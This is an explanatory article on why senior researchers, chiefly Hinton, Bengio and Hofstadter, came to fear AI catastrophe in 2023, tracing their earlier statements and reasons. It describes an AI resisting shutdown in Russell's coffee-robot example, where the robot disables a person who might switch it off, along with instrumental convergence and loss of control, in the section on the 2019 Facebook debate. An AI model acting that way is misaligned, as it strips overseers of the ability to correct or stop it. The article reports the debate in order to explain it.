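# Senior machine learning researchers who came to fear AI catastrophe in 2023

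## What happened among senior AI researchers in 2023?

In 2023, several scientists who had laid the foundations of modern artificial intelligence said publicly that they had misjudged it. They had expected machines with human-level abilities to be many decades away, perhaps centuries, but now thought five to twenty years was more likely. They also warned that the result might be a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war or a pandemic, or even human extinction. The best known of them are Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with both men, had the same evidence but did not come to share their fears.

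### Neural networks and language models

An ordinary computer program is a list of instructions that a person wrote. Writing instructions for picking out the cats in a pile of photographs is very hard, so a neural network learns from examples instead. The network is software made up of layers of simple units called "neurons", which only loosely resemble brain cells. Each connection between two neurons has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one influences the other. These weights store what the network has learned. ACM (2019), the computer scientists' professional association, explained that changing them changes the computation the network performs.

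Millions of weights are too many to set by hand, so the standard way to find good values is backpropagation. For example, a network might give "cat" a probability of 30% for a photograph of a cat. The training software compares that output with the correct label to get an error. It then works backwards through the layers and calculates, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller, and by how much. It adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error and moves on to the next photograph. After enough rounds, the network also does well on pictures it has never processed before, which is the goal of training.

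A large language model is a neural network given the same kind of training on text. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, likens the main phase of this training to autocomplete. The network takes in a passage one word at a time and assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. Developers usually add a shorter phase in which people judge the model's answers, because after the main phase alone, a model tends to continue a question instead of answering it.

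That is roughly the whole method, and most of the progress between 2018 and 2023 came from applying it at a larger scale. OpenAI's first GPT model could label short texts but could not generally write coherent ones. GPT-3, two versions later, was useful for a wide range of language tasks. According to Bowman, who was then at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, the two models' designs hardly differ, but GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times as much computation to train.

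The benefit of extra computation is regular enough to put in a formula. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) the company's researchers describe how they forecast the new model's error at predicting the next word:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computation used in training, L is the error, and a, b and c are constants that the researchers fitted to much smaller models. The exponent b is negative, so the error falls toward c as C grows. The forecast was accurate, although the small models together used only about 0.1% of the resources that the full model needed.

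The formula predicts a model's error rate, but not when a model will become able to do arithmetic or write a working program. Bowman describes a laboratory that trains a bigger model as buying a mystery box. People found out that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a handful of examples only after OpenAI had trained it. They discovered that it did better on hard problems when asked to write out its reasoning several months after the public had started using it.

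### The surprise of ChatGPT and GPT-4

Few specialists had expected this recipe to go so far so quickly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 that asked machine learning researchers when machines would be able to do all, or almost all, of the tasks that people can do. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2060. Among the few who had also answered an earlier survey, the 50% date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to mean much.

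Professional forecasters did no better. Bowman describes a competition in which they predicted, in the summer of 2021, how language models would score on two tests in each of the next four years. They had access to experts, plenty of evidence and a cash incentive. A year later, the actual scores had already passed the consensus forecast for 2024. In early 2023, GPT-4 passed the forecast for 2025 on the one test for which OpenAI had published a result.

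GPT-3 had already shocked some language researchers in June 2020. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 of them. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on tasks that his recent doctoral students had spent five years on, and estimated that he could now reproduce such a thesis in a month. Christopher Potts of Stanford set out to show his group that the model had merely memorised things, but after testing it with logic questions, he told them he had failed.

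OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, had the same effect on everybody else at once. At a major language processing conference about a week later, attendees asked one another, apparently in earnest, whether it would be the last. *First Tragedy, then Parse*, by Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, uses the phrase "existential crisis" for the state of their field, referring to researchers' careers rather than human survival.

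OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and reported that it scored in the top tenth of candidates on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass before they can practise. The model behind the earlier ChatGPT had scored in the bottom tenth. OpenAI had not trained GPT-4 for the exam. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis by Martinez that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of July candidates and only the 45th of qualified attorneys, and far lower on the written parts. Even the corrected figure is remarkable for a system built to predict the next word. But GPT-4 also scored in the bottom 5% on Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, and OpenAI warned that it still made up facts and sometimes reasoned badly.

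Researchers had disagreed since well before ChatGPT about whether what language models do amounts to understanding. Emily Bender of the University of Washington and her colleague Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that a model trained only on the form of language can never learn its meaning. In the spring of 2022, 51% of the language researchers in a survey that Bowman cites still thought that some important problems would need structure designed by experts as well as learning from data. The new models made that view harder to believe but did not refute it. A specialist could therefore be very surprised in 2023 and still deny that human-level AI was near.

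### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

In March 2019 ACM gave Hinton, Bengio and LeCun its Turing Award for 2018, a $1 million prize often called the Nobel Prize of computing. Hinton had helped show in 1986 that backpropagation lets a network form its own internal representations of data. Bengio published a neural network model of language in 2000, a direct precursor of the systems behind ChatGPT. LeCun developed the convolutional networks that are now standard for images, and first trained one to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s. LeCun did postdoctoral work under Hinton, and he and Bengio were colleagues at Bell Labs.

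They had also been right when most of their field thought them wrong. In *Neural Net Worth*, a June 2019 profile in Communications of the ACM, Hinton recalled that people in the 1970s thought him "completely crazy" for working on neural nets. By the early 2000s only a small group still worked on them. The vindication came in 2012, when Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in a contest for recognising objects in photographs and almost halved the error rate. Asked in 2019 what young scientists should do when told their intuitions are wrong, Hinton said they should follow their intuitions if they are good, and that if they are bad it makes no difference what one does. Given that outlook, it was notable when he announced in 2023 that his own intuition had misled him.

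Nobody could easily dismiss these researchers' worries by saying that they did not understand the technology or had always disliked it. But LeCun, who has the same credentials, did not share their worries, so deferring to the worried researchers on credentials alone is difficult.

### The events of 2023 in order

The year's first public step was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a petition known as the "pause letter", published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale threats to humanity. Its signatories asked for a six-month halt to training systems stronger than GPT-4. The Institute's page is dated 22 March; Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, says he signed on 29 March.

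Hinton did not sign. He had worked at Google for about a decade, since it paid $44 million for the small company he had started with two students, and he did not want to criticise it or other firms while he was on the payroll. He resigned in April, and the news came out on 1 May in a New York Times interview by Cade Metz, *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (2023). Hinton disputed one reading of the story on Twitter that day, writing that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had behaved very responsibly. The German broadcaster DW reported the correction in *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).

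On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, released the extinction statement, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's press release, the signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The New York Times counted more than 350 signatories. DW noted that LeCun, then at Meta, had not signed.

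Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was a less expected addition because he had energetically criticized systems like GPT-3. In a podcast interview posted on 29 June and transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said he had once thought it would take hundreds of years for a machine to come anywhere near a human mind. Now part of him thought it would take five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea.

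Bengio gave the fullest account of his change of mind on 12 August, in an essay on his website, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). Later that month he told TIME that he and Hinton had reached much the same conclusion without talking to each other. That may well be true of the spring, but the August essay cites a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May for one of its main arguments, so the two men's later statements are not entirely independent evidence.

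The British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in early November. That month, Bengio took charge of the first "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. The host of *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice* compares this commission to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

### What counts as a conversion

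A convert is a researcher whose dated public statements show a move from dismissing catastrophic AI risk, or placing it in the distant future, to treating it as pressing. Establishing this requires a dated earlier view, a dated later view, and the researcher's own reason for the change. Without that reason, outsiders can examine only the person's state of mind. Signing the extinction statement is not enough. Sam Altman signed it while running OpenAI, which had built GPT-4, but his signature does not show that he had ever thought otherwise.

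Bengio fits the description fairly clearly. In June 2019 he told Communications of the ACM that human-level AI "might take a very long time". In August 2023 he estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, and said the performance of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shaken him. Hinton's often-quoted earlier estimate of 30 to 50 years or longer comes from a May 2023 interview. It has to be checked against what he said at the time, because people who have just changed their minds may misremember what they used to think. The date of Hofstadter's change is uncertain, since the person who posted the transcript of his remarks notes that he had been saying such things privately since at least 2014.

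Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also signed the pause letter, but he had been warning about this for years. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) is about how people might keep control of machines more capable than themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had discussed similar questions earlier in *Superintelligence*, and the Future of Life Institute cites both books in the notes to its letter. In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, which Bowman also cites, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Bengio had read Russell's book before it came out. By his own account, he understood the argument but continued his research much as before.

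Researchers who seem to have changed their minds may have revised their timelines, meaning their estimates of how long it will be until human-level or superhuman AI exists. They may also have revised their views of how dangerous such systems would be. Or they may have believed the same thing for years and only now decided to say it.

Researchers who expect human-level AI soon have little reason to fear it if they also expect the systems to be obedient and their owners to be decent. Fearing it takes a further belief about misuse or about people losing control. Bengio makes a related distinction between when human-level AI will arrive and what it will then be capable of. Judgements about timing and danger also rest on different kinds of knowledge. Someone who has trained neural networks for forty years has relevant experience of how fast they improve. But Bengio concedes that researchers cannot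 study the danger with the experiments they are used to, and have to reason more as social scientists do.

The decision to speak also depends on things such as an employer, a reputation or a pension. Hinton, for example, was silent in March 2023, and anyone judging by the signatures on the pause letter would have thought he was unworried a month before he resigned.

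## What had Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter said about AI danger before 2023?

Hinton talked about the dangers of AI long before he left Google, and one of his remarks from 2015 is close to what he said in 2023. Bengio dismissed the threat from superintelligent machines as science fiction in 2018, but by late 2019 he took it much more seriously. Hofstadter criticised language models in public but told people in private that AI terrified him. All three therefore changed their views less suddenly than is usually said.

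### Hinton from 2015 to 2018

Hinton gave the keynote at a Royal Society meeting on AI in London in 2015. Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before, also spoke. The journalist Raffi Khatchadourian was following Bostrom for a New Yorker profile, *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), which records what Bostrom and Hinton said to each other as the meeting wound down.

Hinton told Bostrom that he did not expect AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070," and added, "I am in the camp that is hopeless." He was probably referring to Bostrom's session that day, where Bostrom had complained that people fall into two camps, those who think it is probably hopeless to contain an advanced AI and those who think the problem will more or less solve itself. But when Bostrom asked what he meant, Hinton said, "I think political systems will use it to terrorize people." He believed that agencies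 such as America's National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology.

Bostrom then asked Hinton why he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Khatchadourian compared this to Robert Oppenheimer's remark about the atomic bomb, that scientists who see something "technically sweet" go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

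Khatchadourian asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton said this was like asking if a child can control his parents. He said a baby can control its mother because biology has wired them for it, but otherwise he saw "not a good track record" of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. He seemed about to say more, but another scientist interrupted.

That remark, made in 2015, already contains the core of the argument about loss of control. Hinton used the same example, a mother and baby, when he spoke to Ben Lazarus of The Spectator after leaving Google in 2023. So his doubt about control cannot be what changed that year. But in 2015 he thought the problem was at least 55 years away, beyond his own lifetime. He expected it later than many of his colleagues did. In a poll of AI researchers that Bostrom had recently run, the median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level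 AI by 2050.

The subject was becoming respectable by then. After a conference in Puerto Rico at the start of 2015, many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Signing the letter is weak evidence of fear, because anyone who wanted AI to work well could agree with it.

Hinton sounded more relaxed in a short January 2017 interview, *Four Questions For*. Asked about "true" AI, he answered "probably not" if this meant autonomous agents with human-level perception, language, reasoning and motor control. But he would not rule it out, because he said it is very hard to see more than about five years ahead. He pointed out that ten years earlier, most people in AI would have been sure that a neural network could never learn to translate from raw text alone, and this had since become the method that worked best. He was "not too worried"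 about evil robots taking over the world, which he called a popular fantasy.

His fullest early statement is in Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews with 23 AI researchers and entrepreneurs. Ford conducted the interviews between February and August 2018. The interviewees could revise and expand the edited text before publication, so what they say about the future is more considered than an offhand remark.

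Hinton told Ford that he expected neural networks to become much better than people at some things, such as interpreting medical images, while remaining a lot worse at others, such as reasoning about those images. He thought people were wrong to imagine machines getting steadily better at everything, and that general reasoning was "quite a long time" away.

Ford then asked when a machine would pass a two-hour Turing test, in which it has to converse on any subject well enough to be taken for a human. Hinton gave this "a reasonable amount of probability" of happening in 10 to 100 years, and a very small probability of happening before the end of the next decade. He also thought there was a big probability that something else would wipe humanity out before the hundred years were up. He named two threats "much bigger than AI": a global nuclear war, and a disgruntled graduate student who makes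 a virus that is extremely contagious, extremely lethal and slow to show symptoms. He said people should worry about those, and not about ultra-intelligent systems.

Hinton's later recollection of "30 to 50 years or longer" is a fair summary of this record, but it is tidier than what he said at the time. In 2015 his minimum was 55 years. The range he gave Ford was so wide that 30 to 50 years falls comfortably inside it, but so do the late 2020s. Somebody who says "10 to 100 years" has not ruled out 10, and the change in 2023 was partly that Hinton moved much more of his probability to the near end of a range he had already accepted. (He was also answering slightly different questions. "AI" in the 2015 conversation has no definition at all.)

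In 2018, Hinton's worries about AI all concerned what people would do with it. He told Ford that if AI raises productivity and only the richest 1% benefit, the social system is at fault, not the technology. He wanted governments to treat weapons that kill without a person in the loop the way they treat chemical weapons. He also worried about voter manipulation, and said the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done "a lot of damage". He favoured "lots of regulation", but said he was no expert on it. When Ford asked whether the rewards would outweigh the downsides, he said he hoped so but did not know.

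These answers are compatible with what he had said about control in 2015. Even someone who thinks machines cleverer than people would be uncontrollable can reasonably worry more about nuclear war if such machines are unlikely for most of a century and a war could happen next year.

Hinton's later argument uses much of the same material as two more technical passages in *Architects of Intelligence*. The first is about backpropagation. In an interview in late 2017, Hinton had seemed to say that researchers should throw backpropagation out and start from scratch, which caused a stir because nearly all successful neural networks depended on it. He told Ford that the report had left out the context. He had been talking about the brain, and there were some reasons to think it did not use backpropagation. If it didn't, then whatever it does use "would be an interesting candidate for artificial systems".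 But he said it "would be crazy" to stop using backpropagation in the meantime. In 2018 he still thought of the brain as a place to look for better methods, but in 2023 he would ask whether backpropagation might be better than whatever the brain does.

The other passage concerns how knowledge gets from one mind to another. Hinton explained that a person's knowledge is in the strengths of the connections between neurons. There is no way to hand these over, and they would be useless to anyone else because no two brains have exactly the same wiring, so people have to teach each other by example. He also expected very advanced AI to consist of communities of systems, since a community can get through far more data than a single system, and he thought its members would learn from one another much as people do. Two copies of the same digital network, though, have the same wiring, so one can use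 the other's weights directly. Hinton did not mention this to Ford, but it became a large part of his case for alarm in 2023.

On this record, Hinton later changed his timeline more than his view of the danger, although he also came to see AI as at least as great a threat as nuclear war and engineered viruses. It is hard to argue that he had been hiding his opinions, because he gave them to a New Yorker reporter and to Ford while working for Google. But he gave them only when asked, and he had not campaigned.

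### Bengio in 2018 and 2019

Bengio would not give Ford a date for human-level AI. "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue," he said, adding only that it would not arrive in the next few years. Borrowing an image from LeCun, he said researchers had nearly climbed one hill and could now see a series of others behind it, but nobody could tell how many.

He was more definite about what neural networks lacked. They did not understand cause and effect, so they coped badly with situations unlike the ones in their training data. They could not yet do the slow, deliberate thinking that psychologists call System 2, which he hoped to build out of the same neural components that already handled perception. He also doubted that a computer could get far with language just by reading "lots and lots of text", which is how GPT-3, released two years later, was trained. He thought words had to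 be connected to real things, through images, videos or a robot's surroundings.

Bengio had reason to be careful about predictions, since deep learning had repeatedly surprised him. In 2014, his own group's results in captioning photographs amazed him. He told Ford that a year earlier, he would have said this couldn't be done within a year.

Ford also asked about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings that a superintelligent AI might improve itself repeatedly and threaten humanity's existence. "I'm not concerned about these things," Bengio said, though he thought it was fine that some people studied the question. He said such scenarios were not compatible with how researchers were building AI. He had no idea whether that would change in a few decades, but for the time being he regarded them as "science fiction". He thought the fears might be distracting people from problems that governments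 and companies could address immediately.

There is some tension between having "no clue" when human-level AI will arrive and being unconcerned about what it might do. Bengio resolved it by judging from the systems he knew how to build, which was reasonable as long as those systems were a good guide to the next ones.

But he was already used to warning people about AI. He had spoken out against killer robots and had signed a letter to KAIST, a Korean university that seemed to be moving towards research on them. The university had since told the signatories that it would avoid military systems without a human in the loop. He thought using AI to influence people, in political advertising for example, was dangerous for democracy. He feared governments could use face recognition to build a "Big Brother society", and he did not trust companies to regulate themselves.

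In June 2019, Bengio still thought human-level AI might take a very long time. That autumn, he took the possibility of losing control much more seriously in a public argument on Facebook. Ben Pace's *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread. LeCun had posted "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written for Scientific American. They argued that people overestimate the risk of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, which humans have but an intelligent machine need not.

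Stuart Russell answered with a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose that fetching the coffee is worth 1 point and that there is a person nearby who might switch the robot off first, with probability p. The robot also has a button that disables the person. Its expected scores are then:

leave the person alone: 1 − p

press the button first: 1

The second number is bigger whenever p is above zero, so this robot's best strategy is to press the button, however unlikely the person is to interfere. It doesn't need hatred or a survival instinct to do so. More generally, staying switched on and gaining power are useful steps towards almost any goal, so a capable machine may take them whatever its goal is. This idea is called "instrumental convergence".

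LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it applied only to a fantasy world, in which people are clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and stupid enough to give it a moronic objective without safeguards. He gave five reasons for calm:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself.
- Designers would put safeguards into the objective from the start.
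- They would also keep a way of adding new ones when something went wrong.
- Even a superintelligent machine is a physical object that people can attack.
- A second machine designed only to stop the first would win, because specialised machines beat general ones.

Zador added that killing people is risky for a robot, because people retaliate, and that it would hardly ever be the robot's best strategy.

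Russell replied that companies were already giving powerful systems the wrong objectives, and gave the example of social media software that chose what to show people by maximising clicks. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, pointed out that the company had stopped doing this several years before. Russell thought this proved his point, since Facebook had stopped because the objective was wrong, while LeCun thought it showed that people correct bad effects as they emerge. Their main disagreement was probably about whether people could rely on correcting mistakes after the event. That approach works if the early mistakes are survivable and the system lets people correct it, and Russell doubted that both would always be true.

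Bengio at first acted somewhat like a moderator, asking LeCun to respond to Russell and then summarising the two sides. He thought the disagreement came down to whether people could solve "value misalignment", a gap between what a machine pursues and what people want. He was afraid it was "not clear we can for sure", though it seemed reasonable to think that they would be able to in the future. He wondered whether LeCun and Zador were simply satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not.

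Bengio became less neutral as the thread went on. LeCun suggested that if an AI could get around people's attempts to set its objective, people could build an equally powerful AI to set the objective for them. He compared this second AI to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which evaluates the images another network generates. Bengio, who knew these systems well, replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed discriminator ends up producing just one kind of output. He thought a lot more research was needed before anyone could rely on one machine to give another its morals.

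Bengio acknowledged that future systems might surpass people in ways that could foil attempts to give them harmless objectives. He thought this would probably not happen soon, but said, "It seems hard to me to completely deny that possibility." He liked Russell's proposal to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore avoid actions that might do harm.

His own worry was mostly about misuse. He asked how anyone could guarantee that nobody would stupidly, or more likely greedily, release a dangerous system, even if researchers found a way to prevent rogue AI. This danger did not require superintelligence. He was also nervous that AI could concentrate power in one person or organisation. In his last comment, he explained that smarter agents find it easier to exploit gaps in the rules, and that when they are also more powerful, they do more damage and leave society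 little time to react.

Bengio still agreed with LeCun that this was "quite different from the terminator scenarios" in the media, and he did not expect such machines "for tomorrow". But he thought it was not too early to start thinking about the problem. This was a considerable change from his talk of "science fiction" the year before, though few people seem to have noticed it. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) covered the debate on 10 October, listing LeCun's five reasons and quoting Russell's coffee example, but left Bengio out.

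Nothing in the debate suggests that he expected human-level AI soon, so his timeline had plenty of room to shorten after 2019. He had already changed his view of the danger to some extent, since he accepted the main argument more than three years before he began to act on it. He is unlikely to have been keeping quiet about greater fears, because he was a professor whose main employer was not a technology company, and he had warned people about AI whenever he saw a danger he thought was real.

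### Hofstadter's public criticism and private fear

Hofstadter had always thought that machine intelligence was possible in principle, because the brain is a physical object, but in the 1970s it seemed so remote that he saw nothing to fear. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he guessed that no program would beat every human at chess unless it was generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

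Computer-generated music upset Hofstadter more. The composer David Cope had written a program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), that imitated famous composers using fairly simple statistical pattern matching. Hofstadter arranged for an audience at the Eastman School of Music to hear one of its Chopin imitations and a piece by Chopin, and the theorists and composers there could not tell which was which.

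The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote her doctoral thesis under Hofstadter, went with him to Google in May 2014. She described the visit on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, in the episode *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*. Google's AI engineers had invited Hofstadter to discuss how to advance the field. He told them that AI terrified him and that he hated it. They sat with their mouths open as he spoke.

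Mitchell told Carroll that Hofstadter's fear was "not just that AI is gonna take over". Hofstadter had spent decades thinking about what was most profound in human minds, and he was afraid that it would turn out to be too easy to automate. If a machine could produce Chopin's music with a collection of shallow tricks, that would be "the worst thing in the world to him". Carroll asked whether Hofstadter would be less horrified if the automation proved very hard. Mitchell did not want to speak for him, but her impression was that the harder it was, the better.

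Hofstadter also had more conventional fears. He told Mitchell after the meeting that he was very sceptical about the predictions of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected AI to overtake people within decades, but that they still disturbed him. He thought Kurzweil might be wrong about the dates but right that AI would overtake people, who would then be caught off guard and left behind. He did not want this to happen to his children. He had organised symposia on superintelligent machines in 1999 and 2000.

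Readers of Hofstadter's articles got a different impression. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* points out that his attacks on GPT-2, GPT-3 and deep learning circulated widely, and that many people trusted him as an authority on what these systems could not do. He may still have been sincere, since someone who dreads the success of simple tricks has reason to look for where they fail, and GPT-3 failed often enough to be reassuring. His fear was also no secret after 2019, when Mitchell opened a book with the story of the Google meeting.

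Hofstadter's record is therefore consistent with a shortened timeline and also, much more than Hinton's or Bengio's, with a decision to say in public what he had been saying in private. It is less clear that he changed his mind about catastrophic risk in particular. In 2014 he seems to have been most troubled by the prospect of a machine writing good Chopin, which may be a blow to human dignity but does not endanger lives.

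### Earlier timelines and earlier fears

The dates below are only roughly comparable, because the three men were not all talking about the same level of ability.

| Who and when | When human-level AI might arrive | View of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2015 | "No sooner than 2070" | Governments will abuse it; less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones |
| Hinton, 2017 | "Probably not", but hard to see past five years | "Not too worried" about evil robots |
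| Hinton, 2018 | 10 to 100 years for a two-hour Turing test | Nuclear war and engineered viruses are much bigger threats; weapons and election manipulation are worrying |
| Bengio, 2018 | No date, but not in the next few years | Superintelligence is "science fiction"; killer robots, manipulation and surveillance are real |
| Bengio, 2019 | Perhaps "a very long time" | Unclear whether people can solve value misalignment; misuse and concentrated power are serious risks |
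| Hofstadter, 2014, in private | No date; sceptical that it was near, but unsure | Cheap tricks might reproduce the best of the human mind and leave people behind |
| Hofstadter, up to 2022, in public | No date | Stressed the failings of GPT-2 and GPT-3 |

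## Why did Geoffrey Hinton change his mind?

Hinton changed his mind mainly because he came to think that digital neural networks may learn better than brains. He had assumed the opposite for most of his career. If brains learn better, human-level AI probably has to wait until somebody works out how they do it, and nobody can say how long that will take. But if digital networks already learn better, companies may need only bigger computers and more data. Hinton's remarks in 2015 show that he already doubted people could control a more intelligent machine.

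### Leaving Google

Hinton had more than one reason to resign. When Metz's story came out on 1 May, he had stressed his wish to speak freely. Two days later, at EmTech Digital, a conference that MIT Technology Review hosts, he began with his age instead. He was 75, his memory was getting worse and he forgot to do things when he programmed, so it was "time to retire". His new view of brains and computers came second. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, quotes the interview at length. (AGI stands for "artificial general intelligence", another term for human-level AI.)

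Hinton does not seem to have had a quarrel with his employer. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports from the same conference that Hinton did not think Google had done anything wrong. He thought nobody in a capitalist system could stop Google from competing with Microsoft. He did tell CNN that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving the company.

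Besides his job, Hinton had another reason for not signing the pause letter. "China's not going to stop developing it for six months," he told the New Yorker writer Joshua Rothman. Yet The Decoder (2023) quotes him as saying that companies should not scale their systems up further until they know whether they can control them. The two statements are compatible because he thought that stopping might be sensible but that it was naive to expect it.

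Hinton was 75 when he resigned and probably gave up less than a mid-career researcher would have, so his resignation is only modest evidence of how alarmed he was. But it removed an obvious reason for him to play the dangers down. On the day of the announcement, he told Lazarus that he had been unable to sleep for months.

Metz wrote that a part of Hinton now regretted his life's work. That may have reflected a passing mood or Metz's emphasis. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023), a profile from November, says that Hinton has no regrets and that he had answered one journalist with a link to Edith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien". Hinton said that nobody thought the technology would work when he started, and that even once it was working, nobody thought it would succeed so fast.

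### How far his timeline moved

Hinton was already talking about a shorter timeline while he still worked for Google. In a CBS interview dated 25 March 2023, he said that until quite recently he had expected "general purpose AI" in 20 to 50 years, but that it might now be "20 years or less". He would not completely rule out five years, though a few years earlier he would have said "no way". When the interviewer asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, Hinton put it somewhere between 1% and 100% and added that it was "not inconceivable".

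Five weeks later, he told The New York Times that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". So his memory of his old estimate had shifted by about ten years.

The earliest dated source for the new figure appears to be a tweet from 3 May. A stranger had asked Hinton how soon AI would become smarter than a human, and he replied, "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence." He added that he might be "totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking us", and that people should worry now because nobody really knows. The number soon circulated without the caveat, which Hinton himself did not always repeat. Musto, writing for Fox News, quotes him as telling NPR that human-level AI was "maybe only five years away".

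He was not very consistent about when he changed his mind either. Metz dates the change to 2022, when Google and OpenAI were building systems with much more data. In May 2023 Hinton told the EmTech audience that it had happened "over the last few months". The New Statesman reported that he also said at a talk in Cambridge that month that it had been sudden. Perhaps the new models began to impress him in 2022, and he drew his conclusion about brains early the next year.

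Hinton's argument about brains could show that digital systems will eventually overtake people, but it can't show whether this will take 5 years or 50. He relied on extrapolation to estimate the speed, asking Metz to compare AI with how it had been five years earlier and then to "take the difference and propagate it forwards". This is a reasonable way to guess, but it assumes that progress will not slow down, and in 2017 he had said that it is very hard to see more than about five years ahead.

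### Why he had trusted the brain

Hinton began working on neural networks because he wanted to know how the brain computes, and he expected the answer to lead to better AI. In about 2016, Robinson asked him what excited him most in his research, for *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*. Hinton said he suspected that the neural networks of the day were not the best kind, and that there might be "much better types that can learn from far less data". He was searching for these, which would also reveal more about how real brains learn. He thought it would probably be quite a long time before anyone needed to worry about machines taking over.

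In the same interview, Hinton briefly raised the idea that would alarm him in 2023. At the time, researchers found it hard to train networks with more than about a billion weights, roughly as many as in a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. He expected networks to reach a trillion within five years. A human brain has far more than that, but he said if the computers' learning rule was better than the brain's, a trillion "is all we will need" to surpass it. He presented this only as a possibility, and it did not affect his research plans.

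He had also underestimated how much faster computers would get. In the early 1970s, the British government asked the mathematician James Lighthill whether AI research was likely to succeed, and he concluded that it was not. Hinton told Rothman that Lighthill was right if you assumed, as everyone did, that computers might get a thousand times faster but not a billion times. He then worked out in his head that if a program had been running on a fast research computer from 1985 to 2023, the fastest AI systems of 2023 could catch up in less than a second. Thirty-eight years is about 1.2 billion seconds, so they would have to be more than a billion times faster.

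Old methods can become much more useful when computers improve greatly. Hinton had found backpropagation "so unsatisfying intellectually" and much preferred a method of his own, the Boltzmann machine, but backpropagation worked better.

### Mortal computation

In his last few years at Google, Hinton tried to build AI on hardware more like a brain. Digital computers keep software separate from hardware. They store a neural network's weights as numbers, and any compatible computer can use them to get the same results. This requires very precisely made chips, which use a lot of power to keep every operation exact.

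A brain does not separate software from hardware, because the strength of a connection is a physical property of two particular cells. Hinton wanted chips that worked similarly, with each weight built in as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows. The chips could be imprecise, because each would learn to use its own quirks. He told Rothman that an AI might then run on thirty watts instead of a megawatt.

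The drawback is that nobody could copy what one of these machines had learned. Its weights would be useless in a chip with different quirks, so every machine would "have to go to school", and its knowledge would disappear when the hardware broke. Hinton called this "mortal computation".

Backpropagation is a poor fit for such a machine. To work backwards from an error, the training software needs an accurate description of what each part of the network did, and nobody has one for a chip with so many quirks. Hinton's Forward-Forward paper of December 2022 proposes a method that doesn't need this description. The researcher feeds the network real examples and made-up ones, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real examples and weakly to the fakes, without any error signal from the layers above.

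Hinton explained what he had concluded from this work in a public lecture in Cambridge on 25 May 2023, "Two Paths to Intelligence". According to his abstract, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), an old analogue computer can teach a young one to mimic its outputs, but this is "slow and painful". Digital computers can directly share what they learn, and can use backpropagation, which scales much better than any method researchers have found for analogue hardware. He therefore thought that large-scale digital computation was "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biological computation, and might soon make machines much more intelligent than people.

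Hinton's work on making AI more like the brain persuaded him that the brain was the inferior design. He found that a brain-like machine would have to give up almost everything that made ordinary machines so good at pooling knowledge.

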